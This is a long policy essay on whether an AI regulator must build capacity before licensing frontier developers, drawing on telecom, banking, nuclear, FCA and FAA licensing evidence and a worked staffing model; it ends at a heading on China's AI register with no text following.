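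*Does sequencing matter?* (Wallsten, 2002) uses data on 197 countries from 1985 to 1999 to compare countries that set up a separate regulator before privatising their phone companies with countries that did not. The first group had more investment in telecommunications, more fixed lines and more mobile phones. Investors also paid more for phone companies in those countries. Wallsten's explanation is that buyers want compensation for risk when they don't know what the rules will be.

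This is good evidence that early regulators and better phone services went together, and weaker evidence that one caused the other. A government organised enough to create a regulator before a sale may also have better courts and a more stable economy, both of which attract investors. A separate regulator can also exist in law but have few staff and little expertise.

Other telecoms research shows a less consistent pattern. Estache and Goicoechea (2006) found that private investors in developing countries arrived, on average, slightly before the regulators did. They concluded that a country doesn't need a regulator to attract private operators. Cambini, Ahmed Ezzat and Staropoli (2017), in *The importance of sequencing regulatory reforms in the telecom sector*, studied 17 Middle Eastern and North African countries from 1995 to 2010. In a conference version of the paper, they reported that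 a regulator created before competition was introduced could partly substitute for competition among fixed-line companies, but not among mobile ones.

*Competition, Regulation and Privatisation of Electricity Generation in Developing Countries* (Zhang, Parker and Kirkpatrick, 2004) covers 25 developing countries from 1985 to 2001. It uses a fixed-effects regression, which compares each country with itself over time and so removes lasting differences between countries. It also adjusts for income, industry, urbanisation and a measure of economic freedom. Separate variables mark whether a country had a regulator, whether it had privatised any generation, and whether the regulator had come first.

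Neither setting up a regulator nor privatising had a significant effect alone, but the order of the two reforms did. The researchers' estimates imply that countries which set up a regulator before privatising produced about 6% more electricity per person and had about 4.5% more generating capacity per person than countries that made both reforms in another order. Their power stations also ran closer to capacity, though this result was significant only when the researchers allowed for a year's delay. The results on output per worker were inconclusive, partly because the employment figures were poor.

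The result depends on few countries. Going by the dates Zhang and colleagues list, only eight of the 25 countries clearly created their regulator in an earlier year than they privatised. Seven are in Latin America and the other is South Africa. Two of the eight, Nicaragua and South Africa, privatised only in 2001, the last year of the data. The gap between creating the regulator and privatising was often short, at one year in Argentina and Bolivia and two in Colombia and Peru.

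It is also hard to tell whether the regulator made the difference. Bolivia, Chile, Colombia and Peru had introduced competition as well as a regulator before privatising, and Zhang and colleagues found similar benefits from introducing competition before privatisation. They tested the two sequences in separate regressions, so the benefit of an early regulator may be a benefit of early competition.

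The researchers also acknowledge that they counted a country as having an independent regulator if it claimed to have an agency outside a ministry's direct control, however weak the agency. They worry, too, that governments may have sold their worst power companies quickly and taken more time over the better ones. Regulators set up before a sale would then look successful because they happened to oversee stronger companies.

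Wallsten, like Zhang and colleagues, measured how much of a service people received, not whether a regulator prevented accidents. For AI, their work supports the idea that clear rules encourage investment more than it supports the argument about false assurance. An investor in a frontier developer might well prefer published rules to the secret framework the US adopted in August, so the industry has its own reason to want a competent regulator.

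### Banking crises

Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache's *Financial Liberalization and Financial Fragility* (1998) is more relevant to safety because it is about disasters, in this case banking crises. They used data from 53 countries between 1980 and 1995 to test whether countries that freed their banks from government controls then had more crises, and whether strong institutions made a difference. They counted a country as liberalised from the first year its government let banks set some of their own interest rates, then estimated the chance of a crisis while adjusting for growth, inflation, trade and the state of the banks.

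Liberalised periods made up 63% of the observations but contained 78% of the crises. The link was also strong in the adjusted estimates. The model correctly predicted 20 crises in liberalised countries. When the researchers recalculated as if those countries had kept their controls, the model no longer predicted 11 of them.

Weak institutions made liberalisation much more dangerous. The estimates imply that liberalisation multiplied the odds of a crisis by nearly six in countries that scored zero out of six for law and order, and by about 1.7 in those that scored three. In countries that scored six, it reduced the risk at least slightly. Low corruption and reliable enforcement of contracts also made liberalisation less dangerous.

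The crises tended not to come immediately. When Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache counted only the first three years after liberalisation, they found no significant effect. This may be partly because reforms were gradual and they counted from the first step. If AI follows the same pattern, a government could learn little from a few quiet years about whether it had admitted new developers too early.

They also suggest that freer entry might make banks less careful, because competition cuts profits and makes a banking licence less valuable. A bank with less to lose may take bigger risks unless supervisors become stricter. The evidence on profits is mixed. Banks in liberalised systems earned lower returns on equity, but two other measures of profit showed no clear link to liberalisation. If the same reasoning holds for AI, the threat of withdrawing a licence may deter OpenAI, which has a large business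 to protect, more than a struggling newcomer.

Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache recommend caution about liberalising where supervision is undeveloped, and supporters of capacity-first approaches can fairly cite them. But they tested how strong a country's institutions were, not whether it had built them before liberalising. Their measures also describe the legal system and civil service in general rather than the skill of bank supervisors. They suggest that supervisors may learn some skills only gradually, by doing the job. If so, a government that won't admit any new firms until its regulator is fully competent may never admit any.

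### The Emirati nuclear regulator

The United Arab Emirates gives a clearer example of a regulator that came before the industry it licenses. It created the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation in 2009, when it had no nuclear power stations. In December of that year the country chose a South Korean consortium to build four reactors at Barakah. The regulator licensed construction of the first two in July 2012 and issued the first operating licence in February 2020.

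This order broadly follows the Milestones approach of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body. The IAEA divides a country's first nuclear power programme into three phases, in which the country studies whether to build a reactor, prepares to order one, and then builds it. The government should set up an independent regulator during the second phase, and the regulator must be ready to oversee a working reactor by the end of the third. Training, funding, waste and emergency planning have to advance at the same time.

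The United Arab Emirates committed itself to nuclear power before its regulator was fully formed. It chose a builder within months of creating the agency, which then grew while the consortium prepared and built the plant. The legal authority to refuse a licence came first, along with enough expertise to use it at each stage. The regulator had a year or more to prepare for the construction application, and it issued the first operating licence more than ten years after its creation.

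The Emirati nuclear regulator also had a lot of help. Its first director general, William Travers, had been a senior official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. South Korea's regulator had already reviewed the design of the Korean reactors, and the Emirati regulator could draw on that review. An AI regulator can't get equivalent help, because although UK AISI can share methods and experience of testing, no government has spent decades licensing frontier models.

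### Developers that are already operating

Governments in these cases could largely choose when to start. A state could delay selling its phone company until a regulator was ready. The first Emirati reactor started about three years later than planned, partly because the operating company needed more time to prepare its staff. The delay carried no risk of a reactor accident because no reactor was running yet. Frontier AI developers, however, already train and release models, and they will continue while a government recruits its testers unless the law stops them.

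Bank liberalisation is the closest of these comparisons in one respect, because the banks were already operating and governments changed how much freedom they had. But a finance ministry could usually keep its existing controls while it trained supervisors, whereas most governments have no comparable controls on frontier AI. California's SB 53 is an exception, which is why Khan's warning about repealing state laws too early matters.

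A government can still build its regulator first for AI companies that have not yet reached the frontier. It could require them by law to get a licence before training a model above a certain capability, and develop its tests while they work towards that level. It would have less time than the Emirati regulator had, and the frontier would probably have moved by the time the tests were ready.

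## What happens to developers while the regulator is not ready?

A regulator that is still hiring may have more developers to review than it can handle. The law then needs a default rule for what a developer may do until the regulator finishes reviewing it.

Legislators have four main options, and their choice determines who bears the consequences of a slow regulator. They can bar developers from operating until the regulator licenses them, let them operate without review, give them permission automatically when a deadline passes, or let them operate temporarily under conditions.

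| Default rule | What a developer can do meanwhile | Who bears most of the cost of delay | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No operation until admitted | Nothing that needs a licence | Newcomers and their customers | New UK crypto companies from 2020 |
| Operation without review | Everything | The public | UK buy-now-pay-later lenders in 2021–23 |
| Automatic permission after a deadline | Wait, then release | Developers until the deadline, the public afterwards | OpenAI's blueprint |
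| Temporary permission | Operate, sometimes within limits | The public, less whatever the conditions prevent | UK consumer-credit firms from 2014 |

### Keeping firms out, or letting them carry on

Several of these examples come from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates about 50,000 firms and has more than once had to start regulating a whole industry at once. In January 2020 it began checking whether crypto companies had proper controls against money laundering. According to the National Audit Office's *Financial services regulation* (2023), a new crypto company had to register before it could start operating, but one already doing the same work could apply and carry on trading.

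The strict rule harms a newcomer more the longer the newcomer has to wait. In early 2016 the FCA took an average of 33 weeks to decide an application for full permission to offer consumer credit. A lender can probably survive a wait that long, but competitors might overtake an AI start-up's model before the start-up could release it.

Buy-now-pay-later lenders could operate without review while the government prepared to regulate them. In February 2021 an independent report published by the FCA recommended regulation, and the government announced that it would act on this. In December 2023 the National Audit Office found that the government was still working on the legislation. In the meantime, the FCA used general consumer law to make four lenders' contracts fairer. But it could not generally fine firms for activities outside its remit, so borrowers carried most of the risk. A frontier developer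 in the UK is in a similar position, since it can release a model whether or not UK AISI has tested it.

### The deadline in OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's blueprint would have Congress set a deadline for CAISI to evaluate a model, though OpenAI doesn't suggest how long CAISI should have. If CAISI missed the deadline because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could release the model without penalty. Developers could also show their models to outside testers during CAISI's review, and the largest developers would need periodic assessments by certified private bodies. Neither provision guarantees that anyone independent has tested a particular model before its release.

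Khan objects that the rule constrains developers least when CAISI is busiest. Under the blueprint, a developer can ignore CAISI's advice, but it has to publish the findings and explain how it responded. That requirement is the only pressure on the developer before release, and it disappears if CAISI misses its deadline, because there are no findings to publish. Khan points out that releasing a model when the regulator is too busy to look at it reverses the usual logic of precaution. She contrasts the blueprint with a framework that Anthropic published eight days later, which would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

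Suppose CAISI can complete two evaluations in the statutory period, and five developers submit models in the same week. Three of the models would be released unevaluated. Submissions could easily cluster like this, since developers like to respond quickly to each other's releases. A developer that wanted to avoid an evaluation could also choose to submit in a busy week.

Khan suggests either funding CAISI to match the number of evaluations or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. In the example, one extension of the same length would let CAISI evaluate two more models, and a second would let it evaluate the last. But extensions work only if the rush is temporary. If five new models arrive every period, the queue keeps growing, and extensions only delay the choice between releasing untested models and holding them back. More funding may not shorten the queue quickly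 either. Khan thinks that even with $100 million a year, the tighter limits would be expert staff and secure classified computing, because testing a model takes much less computing power than training one.

There is still a good case for a deadline. An agency with no deadline can keep a model off the market indefinitely without ever refusing it, which leaves the developer with no decision to appeal. Khan accepts that OpenAI has a legitimate reason not to want a single government censor between a company and its customers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, considers compulsory evaluation hard to oppose if it has a time limit and can't block a release by itself. He expects that a truly alarming result would lead national security officials to act whatever their formal powers, and that the major developers would cooperate.

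Given the US government's actions in June 2026, this seems a fair prediction of how officials would behave. But it depends on CAISI finishing the evaluation before the deadline. Otherwise, officials would have no alarming result to act on.

A regulator can also have a deadline without applicants automatically getting permission when it is missed. The FCA has a statutory target to decide authorisation applications within three months, and the National Audit Office reports that it missed this target in each of the three years to 2022–23. The pressure on the FCA was political. The Treasury wrote to it in December 2022 to call its operational effectiveness a key priority, and the FCA began publishing more figures on its speed. The effect so far was modest, as the share of applications decided on time rose from 85.7% in 2020–21 to 87.5% in 2022–23. Any deadline may also lead reviewers to check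 applications less carefully, a problem researchers have studied in drug approval.

### The UK's temporary permissions

On 1 April 2014 the FCA took over the regulation of consumer credit from the Office of Fair Trading. It could not examine every lender and credit broker at once. Any firm with a licence from the old regulator could get "interim permission" by supplying some information and paying a fee (FCA, 2024). The FCA then called in firms in batches, starting with the kinds of business that posed the greatest risk to consumers. It included some lower-risk firms to keep the batches manageable.

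The FCA's *Data Bulletin* (2016) reports that almost half of the 49,472 eligible firms, 23,829, cancelled their interim permission or let it lapse. Of these, 6,241 went on to work under another firm's authorisation and 527 applied later, which leaves about 17,000 that did neither. The FCA interviewed a sample of the firms that did not intend to apply. Most planned to carry on, either because they thought they no longer needed authorisation or because they would work through another company. Another 15% blamed the cost of applying or of regulation for closing or giving up consumer credit.

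Nearly all firms that did apply succeeded, whereas most crypto companies, which the FCA began to register six years later, did not. The crypto figures below come from the FCA's *Information on registration applications under 5MLD for the use of cryptoassets* (2022) and include both new companies and the 106 that had temporary registration.

| | Consumer-credit firms with interim permission, to March 2016 | Crypto companies, January 2020 to May 2022 |
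|---|---|---|
| Applied | 25,643 | 273 |
| Approved | 21,450 | 35 |
| Withdrew | 656 | 139 |
| Rejected for missing information | Not reported | 21 |
| Refused | 19 | 4 |
| Still waiting | 3,518 | 74 |

Refusal numbers are misleadingly low because firms that expect a refusal often withdraw. The FCA lists this among the common reasons crypto companies withdrew. Peer-to-peer lenders, which match savers with borrowers online, are an extreme case. FF News' *No peer to peer applications rejected by the FCA* reports that by June 2018 they had made 373 applications and withdrawn 310, and the FCA had rejected none.

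The FCA improvised the crypto scheme because it could not assess every application in time. According to Central Banking's *FCA fails to register crypto asset firms by cut-off*, this was partly because many applications were complex or poor and partly because the pandemic stopped staff from visiting some companies. The FCA let existing companies that had applied before 16 December 2020 continue trading until July 2021. Its *Temporary Registration Regime extended for cryptoasset businesses* then moved the end date to 31 March 2022, because an unusually large number of companies were failing to meet the standards. Regulation Tomorrow's *Update on FCA temporary registration regime for cryptoasset businesses* (2022) reports that the scheme closed on 1 April, except for a few companies that were appealing or winding down. An existing company with inadequate controls could therefore have traded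 for more than two years after the FCA became its supervisor.

### How much harm did they do?

There are signs of harm in both schemes, but no good measure of it. The FCA told a parliamentary committee that about 85% of crypto applicants could not show that they met the minimum standards, according to Solicitors Journal's *Majority of crypto-asset firms unable to demonstrate that they met AML/CFT standards*. In a few cases the FCA found likely financial crime or direct links to organised crime, and CoinDesk's *UK's FCA Flagged Some Crypto Firms Seeking Regulatory Approval to Law Enforcement* (2023) reports that the FCA passed these to the police and other agencies. The figures cover all applicants, so they don't show how many of the suspect companies were trading with temporary registration.

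The public reported more than 3,150 crypto scams in 2020 and more than 6,300 in 2021, but unregistered fraudsters may have run most of them. Customers of the temporarily registered companies had little protection if something went wrong, because the FCA had no consumer protection powers over crypto. The same was true for customers of fully registered companies.

The consumer-credit scheme had a different weakness, because a permission that a firm gets without an examination is only as reliable as the register that records it. The FCA gave Regal Pawnbrokers interim permission in 2014. In November 2015 a director of another company, Collateral, changed the interim register to show a different name against that permission. Weak firms could also delay leaving. RPC's *FCA's figures for authorisation applications leave many unanswered questions* notes that a firm could challenge a proposed rejection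 and continue trading until the FCA issued a formal decision.

More generally, the National Audit Office found that the FCA could take some action against firms in temporary schemes, but had less information about them to base its decisions on. An AI regulator would have the same problem unless it made reporting and access to models conditions of temporary permission from the first day.

A later scheme was more orderly. When the UK left the EU's financial rules at the end of 2020, 1,475 European firms received temporary permission to keep operating there. The FCA gave each a "landing slot" in which to apply for full authorisation, to spread out the applications. Only 511 firms applied, and the FCA had dealt with 384 of them by July 2023. The scheme was due to end that December. Firms that didn't want authorisation had to move into a separate arrangement for closing their UK business.

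### Provisional licences

The British government plans a temporary licence for financial start-ups, according to Herrington Carmichael's *UK Government and FCA progress the Provisional Licence Regime*, which summarises a Treasury paper of December 2025. The FCA would examine a new firm before letting it start, but would judge it by what is reasonable at its stage of development. The licence would last up to 18 months, with extensions in limited circumstances. The FCA could restrict the type and amount of business the firm did and would monitor it more closely than usual. A firm that failed to win full authorisation would have to close its regulated business, and would have to show at the start that it could do so without hurting customers.

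The FCA's earlier schemes let existing firms keep operating before it had examined them. Provisional licences would help new firms, and only after the FCA had examined them. They would exclude activities that the government has only just decided to regulate, so they would not help an AI regulator, which would face an entirely new industry. They also need an act of Parliament, which the government has promised only when Parliament has time for one.

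Some of the conditions would suit AI well. A regulator could limit how many customers a new model serves, insist on prompt reports of accidents, and require a plan for switching the model off. The FCA might forbid provisional firms from doing business whose effects outlast the licence, such as pension advice. The equivalent in AI is releasing an open model. Temporary permission to do so is in practice permanent, because a company can switch off a model on its own servers when the permission expires but can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

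### Are the developers left waiting more dangerous?

One argument against making developers wait is that the regulator may most need to examine the developers it hasn't reached yet. This argument applies unless the law stops waiting developers from training models as well as releasing them.

The FCA's figures give it some support. Of the consumer-credit applications that the FCA had decided by March 2016, new firms withdrew about 10% of theirs, compared with 3% for firms with interim permission. This may exaggerate the difference between new and existing firms, because many weak existing firms had probably let their permissions lapse instead of applying. The contrast between the two industries is much larger. Consumer-credit firms with interim permission had held licences from the previous regulator, whereas most crypto companies had no experience of this kind of supervision, and most of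 them failed.

The leading AI developers have little experience of compulsory supervision, but several have worked with government testers for years. A newcomer may have neither that experience nor a large security team. However, its models will usually be less capable than the leaders' models, so they may pose less risk even if they are poorly guarded. A regulator short of staff could follow the FCA's approach to consumer credit and call in developers in order of risk, even if they applied in a different order.

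### Do licences protect the companies that already have them?

Temporary permission can favour incumbents. If only existing developers receive it, OpenAI and Google could keep selling their models while a start-up waited for a full licence, as new crypto companies had to in 2020. A regulator could avoid this by offering newcomers temporary permission too, with tighter limits.

Wheeler's complaint about radio spectrum licences suggests that such advantages tend to last. His alternative, in a Brookings article, is a set of standards that any company can meet. For example, the Federal Communications Commission required Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that gave off a weak radio signal, to meet its limits on interference, but did not decide who could make toys. This works well for toys because a radio signal is easy to measure. But if an AI standard required weeks of expert testing, newcomers would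 have to queue for the tests instead of the licence.

City AM's *Cryptoasset approvals surge as FCA softens stance* reports 13 approvals of crypto companies in the year to April 2026, more than double the number in 2024, while applications fell from 27 to 22. The article suggests that earlier rejections may have put companies off applying. The numbers are too small to show whether they did, and changes in the crypto market could also explain the fall.

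A new American bank can't open until regulators approve it. More than 100 opened each year before the financial crisis, but afterwards new openings almost stopped. *Where Are All the New Banks?*, a 2014 working paper by the Federal Reserve economists Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, used data going back to 1976 to estimate how economic conditions affect the number of new banks. It concluded that at least 75% of the fall would have happened even without the stricter regulation that many people blamed, because a weak economy and low interest rates had made banking less profitable.

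Regulation may not have caused most of the fall in new banks, as some people claimed, but it could still account for up to a quarter. Its separate effect is hard to measure because the rules became stricter while the economy was weak. A licence could be a bigger obstacle in AI, where investors are eager to fund companies, than it was in banking, where few people wanted to start one. However, the cost of computing already keeps most companies from training frontier models, and a licence would make no difference to them.

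### When "not ready yet" never ends

Political scientists have had a similar argument about democracy. Some believed that a country should establish the rule of law and an effective state before it holds competitive elections. Carothers (2007), in *How Democracies Emerge*, called this the "sequencing fallacy" and argued that this belief helps postpone democracy indefinitely.

Carothers's main objection is that sequencing relies on autocrats to build impartial courts and a civil service with its own authority, which would threaten their power. He thinks a country first needs a minimally functioning state with a monopoly of force, but that it shouldn't wait for efficient, impartial institutions. Where conditions are difficult, he recommends gradualism, which means introducing real political competition in small steps, such as local elections or space for independent media.

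Mansfield and Snyder (2007), in *Exchange*, replied that countries are especially prone to civil and international war when they start to move from dictatorship towards elections. Countries that already had a working bureaucracy and the basis of a sound legal system had often made the change peacefully. They therefore wanted to build institutions before mass elections wherever possible. They also warned that holding elections first can do lasting damage, because it mobilises illiberal groups that are strong enough to block democracy later.

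Both arguments have parallels in AI regulation. Carothers's point about autocrats applies if the people who decide when a regulator is ready would rather not have one, as would be true of Congress if it put off compulsory testing by underfunding CAISI. His distinction between a minimal state and a well-functioning one fits the case for starting registration and reporting before approvals. Mansfield and Snyder's warning about hostile groups resembles Wheeler's complaint about licence holders, since companies licensed under weak rules may become rich enough to prevent stronger ones.

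However, Carothers's case is weaker for licences than for elections. Delaying elections denies citizens their right to vote, while a company has a much weaker claim to release a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. Neither side in the debate was studying regulators, so their evidence can't show how long agencies usually take to become ready.

The FCA's record is mixed. Its temporary schemes had closing dates, and it moved the date of the crypto scheme by less than nine months. Buy-now-pay-later lenders had no such date, and almost three years after the government's announcement they were still waiting for a law. Crypto companies were partly regulated while they waited for the full regime. The FCA started with money-laundering checks in January 2020 and expects the full regime to begin on 25 October 2027, almost eight years later (FCA, 2026). Customers had limited protection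 during those years, but the partial regime let the FCA keep out many companies that could not meet its standards.

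## Is a regulator's capacity a fixed ceiling?

When the FCA let thousands of firms operate with temporary permission, it expected to examine them all eventually. An AI regulator can expect the same only if its capacity can grow. If it can oversee only a fixed number of developers, however much money and time it gets, every developer beyond that number will be permanently shut out or left unexamined.

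People who doubt that a regulator can take on more developers may have in mind a limit on how many it can ever oversee, or a limit on how fast it can add them. Under the first, the regulator could never oversee more than, say, ten developers. Under the second, it could not go from ten to twenty within a year, but could in three. The law should treat these cases differently, because a limit on the total would justify a permanent cap on the number of licences, while a limit on speed justifies only a queue.

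Some regulators are already very large, so a low limit on size seems unlikely. The FCA covers about 50,000 firms. In March 2010 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had nearly 4,000 inspectors overseeing 13,089 airlines, repair shops, pilot schools and similar businesses, according to *Aviation Safety* (2010), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO.

The limit on CAISI's capacity is a political choice rather than a fixed ceiling. Its flat budget has left it little room to grow, whatever its staff learn, but Congress could change that with a single act.

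### Why a regulator can't double overnight

The economist Edith Penrose argued in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959) that companies could keep growing almost indefinitely, but only by a limited amount in any one period. Many other economists assumed that a company eventually became too big to manage well.

She argues that a company needs managers who know the company and each other to plan and run its expansion. They can gain this knowledge only by working there, so the company can't hire people who already have it. Its existing managers have to teach the newcomers and work with them, which takes time away from their other work. Once the newcomers have enough experience, they and the existing managers have time for further expansion. A company that hires faster than this ends up with many people who can't yet work well together.

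Suppose CAISI hires an engineer from OpenAI. She may be better at attacking models than anyone already there, but she won't know what evidence would stand up in court, which of a developer's claims CAISI checked last year, or how it handled a similar case. The people who test the models have to teach her, which leaves them less time for testing.

Penrose's companies can turn down orders while they train people, but a regulator can't stop supervising the developers it has already licensed. A regulator can sometimes hire experienced people from outside, though, as the Emirati nuclear regulator did when it chose a former senior American official to run it. Penrose was writing about business, and she gives no figure that a government could use to decide how fast is too fast.

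### Learning to supervise by supervising

A regulator could try to skip some of this training by using what others already know. UK AISI might share its testing methods, for example, or a developer might explain its security. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal gave a reason to expect limited results from this in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), a paper about how companies use outside research. They use the term for a company's ability to recognise useful outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. (Elsewhere in this discussion it means the number of newcomers an institution can take in.)

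Cohen and Levinthal argue that this ability depends mostly on what the company already knows. People learn new things by connecting them to old ones, so a chemist gets more out of a chemistry paper than a lawyer does. A company that does its own research therefore benefits from its discoveries and also has researchers who can understand everybody else's. If a company stops investing in a fast-moving field, it may later be unable to tell which new ideas matter, and catching up gets harder the longer it waits.

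The same probably applies to officials who read a developer's safety report. Someone who has tested a few models will notice if the developer gave the model too little time on a task or never tried the attack that worked last time, while someone who has only read about testing may miss it.

A regulator needs to do some supervision to learn how to supervise, which is awkward for the strictest capacity-first approach. It can practise parts of the job without licensing anyone. UK AISI's staff, for example, must have learned a great deal about testing from their voluntary work with developers. But they have not had to inspect an unwilling developer or defend the refusal of a licence, and they can learn those skills only on the job.

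The regulator still needn't admit every developer at once. Its staff may be able to learn enough from a few, and they have more time to learn if they aren't rushing through a long list.

Regulatory sandboxes are an attempt to organise this kind of learning. In a sandbox, a regulator lets selected companies test new products for a limited time under its supervision. The FCA opened one for financial technology in 2016, and the EU AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for AI. Ahern (2025) explains in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* that companies find out how to comply, and regulators find out how the technology works and whether their rules fit it.

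Sandboxes are expensive for the number of companies they help. Ahern calls them highly resource-intensive and notes that little empirical research has examined how well they work. She counts 19 EU countries with financial sandboxes and suggests that a lack of expertise, staff or money may explain why some others have none. If so, the regulators with the most to learn from a sandbox are the least able to run one, much as Cohen and Levinthal would predict. The AI sandboxes are also mainly for companies selling high-risk applications, such as software that screens job applicants, so officials will learn little from them about frontier models.

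### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, but they show how a limit on speed can exist without a limit on size. Suppose that each developer needs a certain amount of supervision every year, and that the regulator also tests every model the developer releases. Then:

developers covered = staff / (supervision per developer + models a year × staff-years per test)

A staff-year is one person's work for a year. Suppose the regulator has 100 staff. Each year, supervising a developer takes 4 staff-years, and testing each of the developer's three new models takes 2. Each developer therefore requires 10 staff-years, so the regulator can cover ten developers.

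| Situation | Calculation | Developers covered |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 / (4 + 3 × 2) | 10 |
| A fifth of staff time goes to training 50 recruits | 80 / (4 + 3 × 2) | 8 |
| The next year, when the recruits can work | 150 / (4 + 3 × 2) | 15 |
| The original 100 staff, with half the work per test | 100 / (4 + 3 × 1) | 14 |
| The original 100 staff, with twice as many releases | 100 / (4 + 6 × 2) | 6 |

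A regulator has a reason to stop licensing developers before it reaches capacity, because hiring temporarily reduces the supervision it can provide while existing staff train the recruits. If it has already licensed ten developers, two of them go without proper supervision during the training year. It could avoid this by licensing only eight at first and using the spare staff time for training.

Training limits how fast the regulator can grow. Each recruit takes 0.4 staff-years of an experienced person's time, so training 250 recruits would occupy all 100 staff for the whole year and leave nobody to supervise developers. At a steadier pace, the growth has no obvious end. A regulator that expanded by half every year would cover eight developers in the first year, 12 in the second and 18 in the third, and could keep growing for as long as it had the funding.

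High turnover would greatly reduce a regulator's capacity, and CAISI could expect it if its experts came only for short "tours of duty". Suppose each of the regulator's 100 staff left after two years. Half would always be in their first year, and the other 50 would spend 20 staff-years teaching them. That leaves 30 staff-years, enough for three developers. This is pessimistic, since a recruit from a frontier developer would probably be useful within weeks. Still, short stays suit testing better than supervision, because much of the value of supervision comes from knowing a company over several years.

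A regulator's capacity can also fall while its staff stays the same size. If developers release twice as many models, the 100 staff can cover only six developers. Faster testing makes up for some of this, but even if tests took no work, supervision would still limit the regulator to 25 developers.

The number of developers could rise too. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that European regulators have probably assumed there would be few enough leading companies to track. This was reasonable while the best models came from the biggest training runs, which few companies could afford. Caputo expects many more companies to reach the frontier if other methods become the main source of progress, and he asks how the EU AI Office would then divide its scarce resources. He accepts that researchers disagree about whether bigger training runs are losing their value.

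The formula includes only staff. Suppose the regulator had one classified computing centre, which could run 24 tests a year. Even with a thousand testers, it could cover only eight developers that each release three models a year. That limit would seem fixed until the government built a second centre. The formula also assumes that the twentieth developer takes no more work than the second. If staff had to spend increasing time coordinating as the regulator grew, the regulator might reach a limit on its size, but the large regulators in aviation and finance suggest that this limit would be far above the number of frontier developers.

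### The American queue for new airlines

The FAA's *AFS Certification Service Oversight Process (CSOP)*, an order from December 2006, limits how fast the agency admits new airlines, repair shops, pilot schools and crop-spraying businesses. An FAA office starts work on an application only when it has the staff to oversee one more certificate holder. Until then, the applicant waits and can't operate.

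The rule makes officials consider how much ongoing work a new business will create before they admit it. It also protects oversight of existing businesses, at least in principle, because the same inspectors handle both certification and oversight, and the FAA tells them to put oversight first.

GAO found 489 applications waiting in July 2010, on top of 1,142 that the FAA was already processing. The FAA did not record how long each applicant waited, and it advised staff not to give applicants an estimate. One company told GAO that it had abandoned an application after spending $1.2 million and never learned why the FAA had stalled.

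The FAA hired 696 inspectors between the start of fiscal 2007 and March 2010, but the total number of inspectors rose by only 9.4%, or roughly 340. About half of the recruits must therefore have replaced people who left, and the inspectors who stayed had to train all 696.

The queue then grew to 1,029 applicants by October 2013, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weak Processes Have Led to a Backlog of Flight Standards Certification Applications* (2014). Of these, 138 had waited more than three years, and one had waited since August 2006.

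A shortage of staff was only part of the reason. The inspector general's auditors compared three offices in the north-west that did similar work. From fiscal 2010 to 2013, Portland completed 28 certifications with 19 inspectors, Seattle completed 14 with 26, and Denver completed six with 15. Each Portland inspector oversaw almost as many existing businesses as each Denver inspector, but certified nearly four times as many new ones. Denver's managers blamed vacancies, but the office had stopped certifying new air operators almost two years before those vacancies arose. Denver's assistant manager also said the office had more unplanned work than others, such as investigating pilots' mistakes.

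The auditors found that managers had left capacity unused. Twenty-five offices had no queue, but Denver's regional managers were not sending applicants to other offices, partly because they didn't know which ones had room. Most offices took applicants in order of arrival, so one complicated airline application could delay the crop-sprayers behind it. Officials could skip a difficult case when they lacked the right staff, but seldom did. Headquarters and the region also kept changing their instructions, and halted new certifications three times between March 2011 and April 2013, partly because of budget problems.

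So a better-run FAA could have admitted more newcomers with the same 4,000 inspectors, though perhaps not enough to clear the queue.

By June 2023 the list had passed 750 applications. Caitlin Locke, a senior FAA official, told an industry meeting that applicants were waiting "two or even three years" for the FAA to start work, according to AIN's *FAA Cutting Lengthy Backlogs for Registration, Certification* (2023). The FAA was receiving two or three applications a day and had the resources for one. At one a day, 750 applications would take about three years of working days, and the list would keep growing unless applicants gave up.

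The FAA responded mostly by reducing the work per applicant. It moved applications for crop-spraying drones to a central process and dealt with 200 of them. It also told inspectors to ask for less paperwork from certain small, simple charter operators, according to Crowell & Moring's *FAA Takes Initial Steps to Reduce Part 135 Certification Backlog* (2023). This is like halving the work per test in the worked example. It is a safe way to gain capacity only if the paperwork wasn't catching problems.

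Later changes make the queue harder to interpret. Under the FAA's *Determine Applicant Readiness for Certification* (2025), a company has to pass a readiness check before it can join the list, and the FAA removes existing applicants who don't respond within 30 days. In a 2025 Federal Register notice, the agency said it would no longer accept incomplete applications and acknowledged a "significant backlog" in recent years. These changes should reduce the time inspectors waste on unprepared companies. But the list can now get shorter without the FAA certifying anyone, and the time a company spends getting ready no longer counts as waiting. V1 Rotate, a consultancy, puts the usual wait at 12 to 18 months, but it sells help with applications and so has an interest in making the process sound difficult.

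The FAA's separate service for approving aircraft and parts began ranking projects in 2005 because it was short of resources, and 47 were waiting in June 2010. It later replaced the ranking system and reported no waiting list, according to AVweb's *FAA Changes Certification Process*. Private individuals and companies do much of the approval work on the FAA's behalf, which probably helped clear the queue.

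Making new airlines wait has not been enough to protect the supervision of existing ones. Behm (2026), testifying to Congress for the Transportation Department's inspector general, said a shortage of inspectors made it hard for the FAA to complete all its required inspections and to retain what its staff had learned. Some offices had not planned for retirements. Fortune (2026) reports that an audit of the FAA office overseeing United Airlines found that inspectors sometimes worked "virtually" when the agency lacked the staff or the money for travel. The inspectors also lacked the training to make full use of United's safety data, and AVweb's *Audit Finds FAA Oversight Gaps At United* mentions barriers to getting that data.

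These audits look for problems, and they don't show that closing the queue altogether would have solved any of them. A single large airline, such as United, can outgrow its inspectors. Even if an AI regulator licensed nobody new, it could have the same trouble with one developer that doubled its releases.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the comparison. The FAA deals with hundreds of small applicants a year under rules it has refined for decades, while an AI regulator would have a few large, unusual applicants. An airline also can't carry passengers while it waits for approval, whereas an AI developer may still be able to train models.

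### China's register of AI services

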